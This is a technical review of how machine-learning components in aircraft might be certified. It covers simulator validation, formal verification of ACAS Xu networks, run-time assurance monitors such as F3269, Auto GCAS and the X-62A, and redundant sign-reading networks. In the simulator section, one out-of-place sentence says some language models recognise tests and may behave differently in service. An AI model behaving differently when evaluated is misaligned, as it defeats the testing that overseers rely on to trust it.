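*PASS* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator for developing camera-based navigation in precision approaches up to CAT III, the category for the lowest visibility. The simulator produces matched camera images, motion-sensor readings and exact aeroplane positions relative to the runway. The team emphasises that realistic-looking images do not show that an error model developed in simulation applies to real flights. They also review several ways of comparing simulated images with real ones, each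 suited to a different question.

| Comparison | Question it answers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Overall statistics of the two collections | Are the images similar on average? | Whether each type of scene is realistic |
| Images of one type of scene at one stage of the approach | Do simulated coastal airports resemble real ones more than they resemble deserts? | Whether the detector makes the same errors on both |
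| Matched images from the same place and viewpoint | Does the simulator reproduce this view? | Views without a matching real flight |
| The same detector run on real and simulated images | Do its results agree? | Other detectors and untested conditions |

Zhu and colleagues' own measure compares types of scene at each stage of the approach, for coastal, mountainous, desert and urban airports. They present it as limited evidence, not as a safety threshold. Running the same detector on both kinds of image is the most relevant comparison for certification because it measures errors directly.

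PASS also records the distance between a runway feature's detected position and its position calculated from the geometry, which would suit such a comparison. A manufacturer could fly real approaches with precise position recording, recreate each one in the simulator and compare the distances. Predicting the errors at a new airport from simulation alone and then flying there to check would be even more convincing.

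Matching the two is difficult even for a stationary runway. Bougacha and colleagues found that the same coordinates could appear in slightly different places from one image source to another, and an error of a few metres at a runway corner made the labels unusable. They had to correct the runway coordinates separately for each source. Without these corrections, a mapping error could look like a detector error.

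Chigot and colleagues showed that training on synthetic night images improves a detector's performance on real ones. They did not test whether its score on simulated nights predicts its score on real nights, and good results from synthetic training are not evidence for simulation credit. A simulator could be good enough to train a network to recognize runway lights and still make the task too easy in a test.

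Some language models can recognise that they are being tested, and assistants built on them may behave differently in service.

Even a well-matched simulator contains only the conditions its makers have included. A million simulated approaches without a miss would support a miss rate below about 3 × 10⁻⁶ in the simulator. Suppose one real approach in 10,000 involves a kind of glare that the simulator cannot produce and that always causes the detector to fail. The true miss rate is then at least 10⁻⁴, more than thirty times the simulated bound, and further simulation would not reveal the problem. The manufacturer would need about 30,000 real approaches to have a 95% chance of encountering that glare at least once.

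## What can be proved about a neural network before it flies?

Tests cover only the inputs that testers try, while a mathematical proof can cover every input in a region. The proof needs an exact statement of what the network must do in that region. The advice tables for collision avoidance provide such a statement, so researchers have tried many of their proof methods on collision-avoidance networks first.

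### A table too large for the aircraft

ACAS X is a family of systems that warn of approaching aircraft and advise how to avoid them. ACAS Xa, the intended successor to the TCAS II equipment on today's airliners, tells pilots to climb or descend. ACAS Xu, for uncrewed aircraft, can also advise turns. Its horizontal part has five possible outputs, called advisories: clear of conflict (no manoeuvre needed), weak left turn, weak right turn, strong left turn and strong right turn.

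The designers modelled encounters as a Markov decision process rather than writing rules for choosing an advisory. The model gives the probability of each possible next situation for every action the aircraft could take now. From this, a computer calculated the expected penalty for each advisory in every situation and stored the results in tables. In flight, the system looks up the current situation and issues the advisory with the lowest expected penalty.

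Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, describe the grid behind the horizontal tables. It has 10 values for the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation, 41 for the distance between them, 39 for the intruder's bearing, 39 for its heading and 12 for the speed of each aircraft:

10 × 41 × 39 × 39 × 12 × 12 ≈ 90 million situations

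There are five such tables, one for each advisory the system may have issued a moment earlier. Together they take up about 4.7 GB (944 MB each), even though they are a much reduced version of the original calculation. A recent flight management computer has 512 MB of memory, according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026), a study from the German Aerospace Center.

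In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018), Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen therefore trained small networks to approximate the table. The version researchers use most has 45 networks, each with five inputs, six layers of 50 neurons and five outputs. Nine of them, at 53 KB each, replace one 944 MB table. In simulated encounters, the compressed system performed as well as the original.

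### Searching for a counterexample

Simulations still leave most encounters untried. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a program of the same name that can prove statements about networks of this size. To prove, for instance, that the network never advises a turn when a slow intruder is far behind, the program searches for an encounter of that kind in which the network does advise a turn. If none exists, the statement holds for every such encounter.

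Each neuron in these networks multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the results. It passes on the sum if the sum is positive, and zero otherwise. This function, called a ReLU, makes the search difficult.

A toy example is a network with one input, x, between −1 and 1, and two hidden neurons. The first neuron outputs max(0, x), the second outputs max(0, −x), and the network's output, y, is their sum. The task is to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. This is true because only one neuron can be above zero at a time and neither can exceed 1, but a program has to work it out from the weights.

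Reluplex looks for an input that makes y larger than 1.5. It first solves the linear equations, which are easy, and temporarily allows the neurons' outputs to be wrong. It might try x = 1 with outputs of 1 and 0.6. The second output should be max(0, −1) = 0, so the program corrects it and y drops to 1. If such corrections do not settle the question, the program splits it into cases. When the second neuron is off, y equals the first neuron's output, which is at most 1. When the second neuron is on, x is negative, so the first neuron is off and y is again at most 1. Neither case allows a y above 1.5, so the statement is proved.

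*DeepSafe* (2017) describes the procedure as sound and complete, meaning that it never proves a false statement and always reaches an answer if it has enough time. That can take a long time because every split can double the number of cases, as *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains. A network with 300 neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex avoids most of them by splitting only when it must, which let Katz and colleagues handle networks about ten times larger than earlier tools could.

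*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of ten properties on the prototype ACAS Xu networks, in which queries took from seconds to days and some never finished.

### Bounds and reachable sets

Abstract interpretation is faster because it starts with a simple description of all possible inputs and calculates one that covers every possible output, rather than examining cases one by one. The simplest description is an interval. In the toy network, each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so y must lie between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the limit of 1.5, because the intervals do not record that both neurons depend on the same x and cannot be high together.

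Newer tools keep part of this connection by bounding each neuron with straight lines. For x between −1 and 1, max(0, x) is never above (x + 1)/2, and max(0, −x) is never above (1 − x)/2. Adding the two gives

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1

The x cancels out, and the tool completes the proof in one pass. The lines are still loose in the middle of the range, where the true output at x = 0 is 0 but the bound is 1. To get a better bound there, the tool can divide the range and draw new lines for each part. For x between −0.1 and 0.1, the same method gives y ≤ 0.1. In a network with many layers, looseness in one layer widens the ranges in the next, so the tool may need a very large number of divisions.

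Reachability analysis tracks the set of possible values through the network. In the toy network, the inputs form a line from −1 to 1. The two neurons turn this line into an L that runs from (0, 1) down to (0, 0) and across to (1, 0). Adding the two coordinates gives the exact output range, 0 to 1. But the neurons have split one straight piece into two, and in a larger network the number of pieces can double at every neuron. Tools can save time by enclosing several pieces in one simpler shape, though this makes the answer less precise.

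The method is especially useful for closed-loop proofs, which cover the aircraft's movement as well as the network. The tool calculates which advisories the network could give, where the aircraft could be a second later, which advisories could follow from there, and so on. Researchers have used it to prove that simplified collision-avoidance networks keep aircraft apart. These proofs depend on assumptions about how each aircraft moves. Any overestimate in one step also carries over into the next, so after many steps the calculated set may include collisions that could never happen.

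### What the tools can do now

Verification tools compete each year on the same queries, using computers of equal cost. In 2025, three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu queries within the limit of 116 seconds each. They proved 139 and found counterexamples to the other 47. The leading tools now combine straight-line bounds with repeated division of the problem, and run on graphics processors.

The table gives the best result by any single tool on five of the competition's benchmarks.

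| Network | Inputs | Weights | Proved | Counterexample found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 13,000 | 139 | 47 |
| Remaining life of an aircraft component | 400–800 | 60,000–262,000 | 39 | 23 |
| Taxiing controller with a modelled camera | 4 | 203,000 | 59 | 1 |
| General image classifier (VGG-16) | about 150,000 | 138 million | 17 | 1 |
| Collins Aerospace image network | 1.2 million | 1.8 million | 0 | 6 |

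The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to prove something about it. A tool proved 17 statements about a classifier with 138 million weights, but each covered only small changes to some or all of the pixels in a single photograph. The ACAS Xu properties cover whole ranges of distance, angle and speed, which a tool can divide because there are only five of them. Halving each range gives 32 regions, whereas halving the range of every pixel in a large image would give more regions than any computer could examine.

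The tools also make mistakes. One benchmark consists of 50 false statements whose counterexamples are hard to find. One tool found all 50 counterexamples, though its developers had designed the benchmark. Two others reported 12 and 18 of the false statements as proved. On another benchmark, with 200 queries about small images, one tool reported 190 statements as proved while another found counterexamples to 29, so the two tools contradict each other on at least 19 queries. The first of these two tools includes a mode based on conformal prediction, which gives only probabilistic guarantees.

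A manufacturer that wanted certification credit for a proof would therefore have to show that the tool that produced it is trustworthy. One way is to have the tool write out each proof so that a much simpler program can check it. Kaulen and colleagues describe this as a longer-term goal for the competition. Other work extends proof methods to more types of network. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), for example, adapts the 2017 method to convolutional networks, which most camera systems use.

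### Ten properties and 90 million entries

Ten properties cover a small part of what the collision-avoidance tables contain. Boniol and colleagues compared five of the 45 networks with the tables point by point. The networks agreed with the tables in 92% to 99% of situations where the table gave "clear of conflict", but in only 57% to 70% of those where it required a turn.

Changes in the tables may explain part of this gap, since the networks date from a prototype. A different turn is not always dangerous, and the networks had done well in simulation. But the comparison shows that a short list of properties does little to constrain a network.

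The team also checked the ten properties against the tables, and four of the properties failed for at least one table. These failures do not necessarily contradict the earlier proofs, because Katz and colleagues checked some properties on only one network, which covers a single previous advisory. It is unclear what engineers should do when a network satisfies a property that the table it imitates violates, because a proof cannot show whether the table is flawed or the property describes safe behaviour poorly.

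### Storing every wrong answer

With a Safety Net, developers don't have to choose properties, because the whole table is the specification. They train a network and run it on every point of the grid. Wherever the network gives the wrong advisory, they store that point and the right advisory in a correction table. In flight, the system checks the correction table first and uses the network only if the point is not there.

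Christensen and colleagues built Safety Nets for HCAS and VCAS, two simplified, open-source systems modelled on the horizontal and vertical parts of ACAS X. They used the same data for training and testing, which is normally a serious fault but is acceptable here because the grid contains every input the network will ever receive.

| | Horizontal (HCAS) | Vertical (VCAS) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
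| Grid points | 2.2 million | 36 million |
| Points the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Corrections stored | about 7,500 | about 810,000 |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the correction tables | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

Both systems fit in current avionics memory and produce an output in under a tenth of a millisecond on a workstation. A less accurate network would only make the correction table longer. Corrections already make up almost all of the vertical system, though the team estimates that a more compact file format would reduce it to about 20 MiB.

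The guarantee applies at the grid points. The horizontal grid has bearings 9° apart, so the system treats an intruder 13° off the nose as if it were at 9°. It always gives the table's advice for the nearest point, but the team has not shown that this advice is right for the actual position. Christensen and colleagues say that the original systems interpolate between neighbouring entries, although Boniol and colleagues describe a nearest-point lookup for ACAS Xu. If the original systems do interpolate, the Safety Net's advice can differ from theirs anywhere off the grid. Another team proved agreement throughout continuous regions for an earlier Safety Net, but only for one value of the time to conflict and one pair of speeds.

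The simplified tables are also far smaller than real ones. HCAS fixes both aircraft at 200 feet per second, while the ACAS Xu standard covers speeds from 0 to 600 knots. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a full-scale horizontal grid would have about 1.2 billion points for each network, compared with 53,792 in their study. If a full-scale network got the same 0.35% of points wrong, it would need about 4.2 million corrections. At 13 bytes per correction in the team's proposed compact format, 40 such networks would need about 2.2 GB, several times the memory available. This is only a rough estimate, because nobody knows what share of points a full-scale network would get wrong, but the published sizes do not apply to a production system.

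### Does EASA require full agreement?

The objectives that Christensen and colleagues quote from EASA's 2024 concept paper require quantified limits on the generalisation error, verification against requirements, and evidence that the model is stable and robust throughout its ODD. These objectives do not require correct outputs across the whole grid, although Christensen and colleagues write in their abstract that EASA's guidelines do. They derived that requirement from the ACAS X standards and earlier research, and they write in their introduction that Safety Nets exceed what EASA requires.

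Full agreement is still a good way to meet several of the objectives. If developers have checked every point, the generalisation error on the grid is zero, and they do not need to estimate it statistically. But full agreement may not be enough for approval. The team says that a wrong advisory could have catastrophic consequences, which would put the function outside EASA's 2024 guidance.

A system with such a complete specification may not need a neural network. Boniol and colleagues compressed the ACAS Xu tables with binary decision diagrams, which store a table as a sequence of yes-or-no questions about the input and merge identical branches. Neighbouring situations usually have the same advisory, so many branches merge. This shrank each 944 MB table to between 1.8 and 2.8 MB without changing any advisory, and the resulting program ran faster on average than the networks.

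The diagrams store only the best advisory and drop the scores of the others, which ACAS Xu needs when avoiding several aircraft at once. The Safety Nets in the DLR study also drop these scores, so they presumably have the same limitation. But for a single intruder, the diagrams give an exact answer, take up little space, and have no learned component to certify.

### Proofs about camera images

Camera systems have no table of right answers, so a proof about one has to use a narrower statement. Researchers usually prove that the system's answer for one image stays the same under small changes to that image. In one of the competition's benchmarks, tools proved this for a camera moving inside a room by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre, a distance that an aeroplane taxiing at 30 knots covers in less than a microsecond.

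Another approach replaces the camera with a model of it. The taxiing controller in the competition uses camera images to steer an aircraft. The benchmark's designers joined it to a generator, a second network that produces an image from four numbers. Two of these give the aircraft's sideways position and heading error, and the other two, each between −0.8 and 0.8, represent everything else that can change in the scene. The combined network therefore has only four inputs, and six of the seven tools settled all 60 queries about it.

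The queries tested whether the controller's output stays close to a simple linear formula. If it does, researchers can use the formula in a closed-loop proof that the aircraft remains on the taxiway. Such a proof would be valid only for images the generator can produce. It assumes that two numbers can represent all relevant variation in light, weather, paint and dirt on the lens, and that the generator draws each scene as a real camera would capture it. If the generator learned only from pictures taken at midday, the proof would not cover scenes with a low sun.

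The generator may also be inaccurate. In a related benchmark, a generator draws a car at a requested distance and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. In 12 of 21 queries, tools found a picture for which the estimate fell outside the permitted range. The error may come from the estimate rather than the picture, but a closed-loop proof would need to rule out both kinds of error.

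Developers could compare generated images with real ones, as they would for a simulator, but the proof would then be only as strong as the sample of real scenes.

### From the proof to the flight computer

Most proofs concern the network as a set of mathematical formulas, or as a program on a research computer. The flight computer runs a converted version, and its arithmetic may differ. Computers round every result to a fixed number of digits, so even the order of addition can change the answer. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits calculates (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 as 100, because it rounds each sum down to 100. But it calculates 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) as 101.

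Such small differences can change an advisory if the network's two best scores are nearly equal. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine and satisfied it on another. A Safety Net could lose its guarantee in the same way. If developers build its correction table on a workstation, the table lists the points that the network gets wrong there. The network might get a point with nearly equal scores right on the workstation but wrong on the aircraft, and the table would not include that point.

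For a system with a finite grid, developers can repeat the check on the flight computer. At the speed the DLR team measured on its workstation, checking all 36 million vertical points would take about half an hour. Boniol and colleagues similarly compared their generated code with every entry in the tables. Most learned components have far too many possible inputs to check them all.

Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, propose a method for such components. They say that a flight version preserves the trained model's semantics if it meets every requirement that the trained model met. They distinguish four levels at which the two versions can match: the mathematical formulas, the number format, the order of operations, and how the processor carries out each operation. Only a match at the last level makes the outputs identical.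 At the other levels, developers calculate how far the outputs can differ before the model breaks a requirement.

The team, from Airbus Helicopters and ONERA, applied this to a network that estimates an aircraft's weight. The strictest requirement was an R², the share of the variation in weight that the model explains, of at least 0.83. The trained model reached 0.841, so an implemented version's outputs could differ from the trained model's by at most 0.008, on a scale with a range of about 1. A version using 32-bit numbers on an avionics processor differed by less than a millionth. Versions using 16-bit and 14-bit whole numbers also passed, but the 12-bit and 10-bit versions failed. The team measured these differences on test samples and left a proof for all inputs to later work.

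A second study, *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche and colleagues, 2026), required an exact match. Helicopters have no sensor for their total weight, so operators add up cautious figures for the airframe, crew, fuel and load. The new estimator calculates the weight at take-off from 14 flight parameters, such as speed, altitude and engine power, each sampled 25 times at half-second intervals. The engineers assumed a safety assessment would place it at Level C.

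The team could not specify the correct aircraft weight for each set of readings, so they wrote statistical requirements instead. The average error had to be below 3% of the maximum take-off weight, and on 2,110 test samples it was 1.9%. These results apply to the flight version only if it behaves like the trained model. The team therefore built nine versions, with different processors, compilers and number formats, and compared each with the trained model on the test set. Eight matched its outputs to the last bit. The ninth differed because its compiler had combined multiplications and additions into single instructions that round once instead of twice. A stricter compiler setting restored the match.

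The engineers did use a proof for a simpler requirement, that no intermediate result in the network grows too large for its number format. Such an overflow can make the output badly wrong. They replaced some of the network's functions with ones whose outputs stay within fixed limits, then used interval bounds to prove that the requirement holds for all permitted inputs. The proof does not show that the estimated weight is correct, but it rules out this kind of failure completely and does not need a table of right answers.

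Camera networks will be harder to transfer because they need much more computing power, often from special accelerator chips. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (Faure-Gignoux, Delmas and colleagues, 2025) examines one such design, which stores its inputs and weights as 8-bit whole numbers. Avionics rules require engineers to trace the compiled network back to the original, but they struggle to do this because the usual compiler rearranges the network in so many steps. The team, from Airbus and ONERA, wrote a simpler compiler that records each step. So far they have run it only in simulators, with a small image network called LeNet-5.

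## Can monitors and backups make up for a component that is hard to predict?

Engineers cannot yet prove that a neural network will correctly identify what is in a camera image, and tests do not establish its error rate in unfamiliar conditions. They can instead accept that some errors will remain and design the rest of the system to contain them. In run-time assurance, a trusted monitor checks a less trusted component and switches to a safe backup when a limit is near. The monitor must be able to detect danger without relying on the component. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a research report for the FAA, assessed run-time assurance among other ways of reducing risk. Engineers can also use redundancy, in which two different networks do the same task and the system acts only when they agree. This requires networks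 that make different mistakes.

### The monitor, the switch and the backup

The Boeing 777 already has a version of this design, according to *Certified Control* (2021). Its main flight controller is complex and highly optimised. A second controller, based on the simpler control laws of the 747, keeps the aircraft within the limits of that older design.

The standards body ASTM has written a general form of the idea for drones, which it says may also suit parts of crewed aircraft. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269, works as follows for a learned autopilot that must never take a drone below 100 metres:

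1. The learned autopilot, which the standard calls the complex function, flies the drone.
2. An input manager checks the data that the monitor and the backup will use. It rejects a compass heading of 400 degrees, for example, and checks that the sensors agree with each other.
3. The monitor compares the drone's height with a trigger threshold, which the designers set above the limit, perhaps at 120 metres.
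4. If the drone sinks below 120 metres, the monitor tells a switch to disconnect the autopilot and connect the backup, which climbs. Exactly one of the two controls the drone at any time.
5. Once the drone is safely above the threshold, the monitor may give control back to the autopilot.

If the drone cannot climb back above 120 metres, the backup may keep flying it safely between the threshold and the limit. If the drone sinks below 100 metres, run-time assurance has failed. Designers also have to prevent "chattering", or rapid switching between controllers. They could return control only at 150 metres, so that a drone hovering around 120 metres does not change controllers every second.

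The monitor, switch and backup must have the assurance level that the autopilot's task requires, as Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explained in *ASTM F3269* while revising the standard. If a failure of the task could be catastrophic, all three need Level A, but the autopilot itself does not. This is the main attraction of the design, because a program that compares a height with a threshold is far easier to develop to Level A than a neural network.

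The system is allowed to operate only where a monitor can detect misbehaviour and a backup can deal with it. If the monitor's terrain map ends at a border, the learned autopilot is not allowed to fly the drone across that border, however well it flies.

Suppose a learned autopilot heads for a limit once in 1,000 flight hours, and the monitor and backup fail to stop it one time in a million. The limit is then crossed at a rate of 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹ per hour. Testers can confirm the autopilot's rate in a few thousand hours. They cannot practically confirm the one-in-a-million figure by testing, but conventional development assurance is designed for parts like the monitor and backup. The applicant still has to show that whatever misleads the autopilot does not also disable the monitor.

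Engineers disagree about which parts of a monitor-and-backup system need the most verification. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes one school that thoroughly verifies the monitor, the decision logic and the backup controller before flight. Another school makes no assumptions about the backup controller. Instead, an onboard computer keeps calculating where the backup would take the aircraft and stores the latest path that stays safe. The aircraft can always fall back on that path, but the calculation must be trustworthy and fast.

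ASTM also warns designers not to use run-time assurance to excuse a poor component. If the autopilot headed for the limit once an hour instead of once in 1,000 hours, the combined rate would be 10⁻⁶, a thousand times too high.

### Switching early enough

F3269 requires designers to count all the time from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery. Take a fighter diving at 30 degrees below the horizontal and 200 metres a second, so that it loses 100 metres of height every second. If the monitor and switch need half a second, and the backup needs another second and a half to roll the wings level, the aircraft descends 200 metres before it starts to pull up. The backup then pulls 5 g, of which about 4 g bends the flight path upwards. The further height lost is

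h = v²(1 − cos 30°) ÷ 4g = 40,000 × 0.134 ÷ 39.2 ≈ 137 metres

The monitor must therefore switch at about 340 metres, 3.4 seconds before impact. If it switches half a second later, the aircraft hits the ground.

Switching much earlier causes a different problem, because pilots sometimes dive on purpose. Suppose that the height measurement has a typical error (standard deviation) of 15 metres, and that pilots practising this dive pull out at 415 metres on average, with a standard deviation of 20 metres. If both follow a normal distribution, the margin that designers add to the 340 metres has these effects:

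| Added margin | Real emergencies in which the switch comes too late | Deliberate dives that the monitor interrupts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0.1% |
| 15 m | 16% | 0.8% |
| 30 m | 2.3% | 3.6% |
| 45 m | 0.1% | 12% |
| 60 m | 0.003% | 27% |

No margin in the table keeps both late switches and interrupted deliberate dives low. A more accurate sensor helps more than a better threshold. With a measurement error of 5 metres, a margin of 15 metres would make 0.1% of switches too late and interrupt only 0.2% of deliberate dives. A faster backup would also help because it would reduce the 340 metres.

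The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is an in-service example of this trade. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up, then returns control once the aircraft is heading clear of the ground. Air Combat Command describes a student pilot who lost consciousness under high g-forces and was less than four seconds from a fatal crash. The F-16 rolled upright, pulled a 5-G climb and levelled off.

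Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* lists the system's three requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because pilots would not tolerate a system that often pulled them out of low-level manoeuvres. Even so, Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports 12 saves involving 13 pilots.

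F3269 uses ground-collision avoidance as an example, with the pilot as the untrusted function. The monitor needs only the positions of the aircraft and the ground, not the reason for a dive, so much the same monitor could be used with a learned autopilot. The order of priorities might need to change, though, because it suits a pilot who is nearly always right. Unnecessary climbs also wouldn't bother a learned autopilot, so designers could choose a larger margin and accept more interruptions.

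Designers could also train the switching rule. In *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a learned rule consistently outperformed a hand-written one in a detailed flight simulator, though the learned rule never returned control to the normal controller after a switch. But the monitor is supposed to be the part engineers can verify. If it is also learned, the applicant has to answer the same questions about the monitor as about the component it watches.

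### Learned agents in the X-62A

Learned controllers have made their most demanding flights in the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School modified for experiments. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the agents learned air combat by reinforcement learning in billions of simulated runs. The simulations had no rules against overloading the aircraft's structure, so the team added them before flight. In September 2023, agents flew dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, often coming within 2,000 feet of it.

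Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reports 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. Two pilots on board switched between AI agents and never had to take over. Edwards Air Force Base also reports that the safety pilots never used their switch to disengage the AI during the dogfights.

In addition to the pilots, the aircraft has a protective system of "safety trips", proven in the late 1990s, according to The Air Current, a trade publication. The system monitors more than 200 limits and, when the aircraft approaches one, disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to the safety pilot. The school's chief test pilot, Bill Gray, told the publication that the team did not change this system when it installed the AI, and that every test therefore counted as low risk. None of these accounts gives how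 many times the system disconnected the AI, so the absence of pilot takeovers does not show how often the agents approached a limit.

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) had analyzed on paper the hazards of a similar test, in which a neural network flies in formation behind another aircraft. The test design had three layers of protection: run-time assurance against collision, the safety trips, and a safety pilot. The analysis assumed that the lead aircraft would turn and change speed only within reasonable bounds. Testers can arrange this on a range, but an airline cannot arrange it with other traffic.

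In May 2025, *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* noted that the X-62A had not used real-world sensors or faced uncooperative opponents. The sensor gap narrowed in April 2026, when AI agents used a live infrared sensor to carry out 27 intercepts in eight flights, as D'Urso (2026) reported in *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*. That month the school also tested safety rules meant to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by the user, according to Tinker Air Force Base's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. In July, DARPA (2026), the US defence research agency, announced that an agent had flown a standard F-16 fitted with an add-on kit. A pilot on board can change between human and AI control with one switch.

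A separate experiment on the X-62A tested the protection itself. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, built a monitor that blends in the backup gradually instead of switching to it all at once:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command

The monitor continually predicts whether the backup could still return the aircraft to a safe condition, such as level flight, without crossing a limit. Far from the limits, λ is 0 and the pilot has full control. λ rises towards 1 as the aircraft nears the point where the backup could no longer save it. In 14 test scenarios over five flights, pilots deliberately tried to exceed limits on g-force, altitude and position, and the system held every limit. These flights are better evidence about the monitor than uneventful ones would be, because the pilots repeatedly gave it something to stop. But the system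 was supervising human pilots. A related filter has restrained a neural-network controller only in a simulation of the X-62A, in *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024).

As evidence for civil approval, the X-62A flights show that a conventional protection system can make it safe to try out an uncertified controller, but they show much less about the controller itself. Even if the same agent had flown all 21 flights, the absence of takeovers would rule out, with 95% confidence, only a takeover rate above about 13% per flight. But the pilots changed agents in flight, and engineers sometimes revised the software within a day. The protection system's last step is also to hand control to a test pilot who is expecting trouble. Colonel James Valpiani, who then led the school, said in April 2024 that no pathway existed to certify an aircraft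 controlled by machine learning, according to Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*.

### A backup that can finish the flight

A civil aircraft without a test pilot needs a backup that can do more than level the wings. Garmin Autoland, an emergency system for small aeroplanes, does much more using conventional software. The FAA approved it on the Piper M600 in May 2020. A passenger starts it by pressing a button, or it starts automatically if the pilot stops responding. It chooses an airport based on the weather, terrain, fuel and runway length, and broadcasts its plan by radio. It flies the approach, lands, brakes to a stop and shuts down the engine. In December 2025 it landed a King Air near Denver after the cabin lost pressure, which Garmin described as the first use in a real emergency.

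Autoland has no learned component. It relies on satellite navigation and stored runway data instead of recognising runways in images, so its behaviour is much easier to specify than a camera system's. However, it needs a satellite signal and a suitable runway in its database, and it cannot detect a vehicle parked on that runway.

A designer might pair a learned pilot with a backup of this kind. If the learned pilot failed in cruise, the backup would have time to choose an airport and land, but if it failed 30 metres above the runway, the backup would have to climb away first. The backup would also have to meet a higher standard than Autoland, which Garmin built for flights on which the pilot can no longer fly and the alternative is probably a crash. A backup that took over from a learned component every few hundred hours would be used on many more ordinary flights, and each unnecessary diversion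 would carry some risk.

### Two networks reading one sign

Redundancy is an option when designers have no conventional function to fall back on. In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023) designed a system that reads airport signs from a forward-facing camera and can warn the crew or brake the aircraft. They judged that this use needs Level C, but their earlier version, which had one network, met only Level D, so they added a second network and a monitor that compares the two.

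The team made the networks as different as it could:

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Design | YOLOv2, which finds and names signs in one pass | Faster R-CNN, which proposes locations and then examines them |
| Layers in the main part | 19 | 50 |
| Programming environment | MATLAB | Python |
| Training images | FlightGear simulator | X-Plane simulator |
| Developer | One person | Another person |

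The monitor forwards the first network's output only if both networks identify the same sign and draw similar boxes around it. Otherwise, it marks the output as invalid. It measures similarity by dividing the area the boxes share by the total area they cover. The team set the threshold at 0.32 so that the system would stay available more than 95% of the time. Two boxes of equal size reach this threshold when they overlap by just under half of their area.

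This design allows each network to stay at Level D while the whole system claims Level C. For five of the 23 extra objectives that the team analysed for Level C, the certification argument relies on the architecture's two independent networks, because the evidence that a conventional program would supply directly does not exist. These objectives include tracing the network to its requirements and measuring how much of it the tests cover.

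If each network fails once in 100 cases and the failures are independent, both fail in 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁴ of cases. Now let c be the share of each network's failures that the other network has as well, and p the failure rate of each. Then approximately

Pr(both fail) = c × p + ((1 − c) × p)²

| Failures in common | Cases in which both fail |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1% | 2 in 10,000 |
| 10% | 11 in 10,000 |
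| 50% | 50 in 10,000 |
| All | 100 in 10,000 |

If the networks share only 10% of their failures, the rate is about 10⁻³, and nearly all of it comes from those shared failures, so fixing either network's other weaknesses would hardly help.

This can happen even if the networks share no design flaw, as long as some images are hard for both. Suppose two sign detectors, like the one in the earlier example, each miss 60% of signs in low sun and about 0.7% overall, and one encounter in a hundred is in low sun. If their misses were independent overall, both would miss the same sign in about 5 of every 100,000 encounters. But even if chance alone decides which signs each one misses in low sun, both miss 36% of those signs. That is about 360 in 100,000 encounters overall, more than 70 times as many.

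Experience with conventional software gives reason to expect that redundant components will sometimes fail together. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs and found that versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *GURU* (2026) reports that design diversity is the established defence in nuclear control systems against software faults shared by identical copies. Diversity reduces shared faults, but designers still have to measure the ones that remain.

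There is little evidence on how often neural networks in aviation fail together. Dmitriev's team measured how much the two networks' boxes overlapped, which shows how often the networks disagree. The team did not count how often both were wrong in the same way, and the monitor cannot detect those cases in service because the networks agree. The second network scored 100% for precision on its own simulated test images, so such images offer few mistakes to compare. To show with 95% confidence that joint failures occur in fewer than one encounter in 10,000, the team would need about 30,000 independent encounters with no joint failure.

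Using two simulators probably helps, since the runway detectors that Bougacha's team trained on X-Plane did poorly on images from other sources. But both sign networks use the same camera, so dirt on the lens affects both. Their training data also cover the same list of conditions: three airports, four kinds of weather and four times of day. That list includes dawn and dusk but not the direction of the sun. Luettig's team saw the effect of such an omission when an unfamiliar green LED fooled both of its networks, because both had been trained on the same LEDs.

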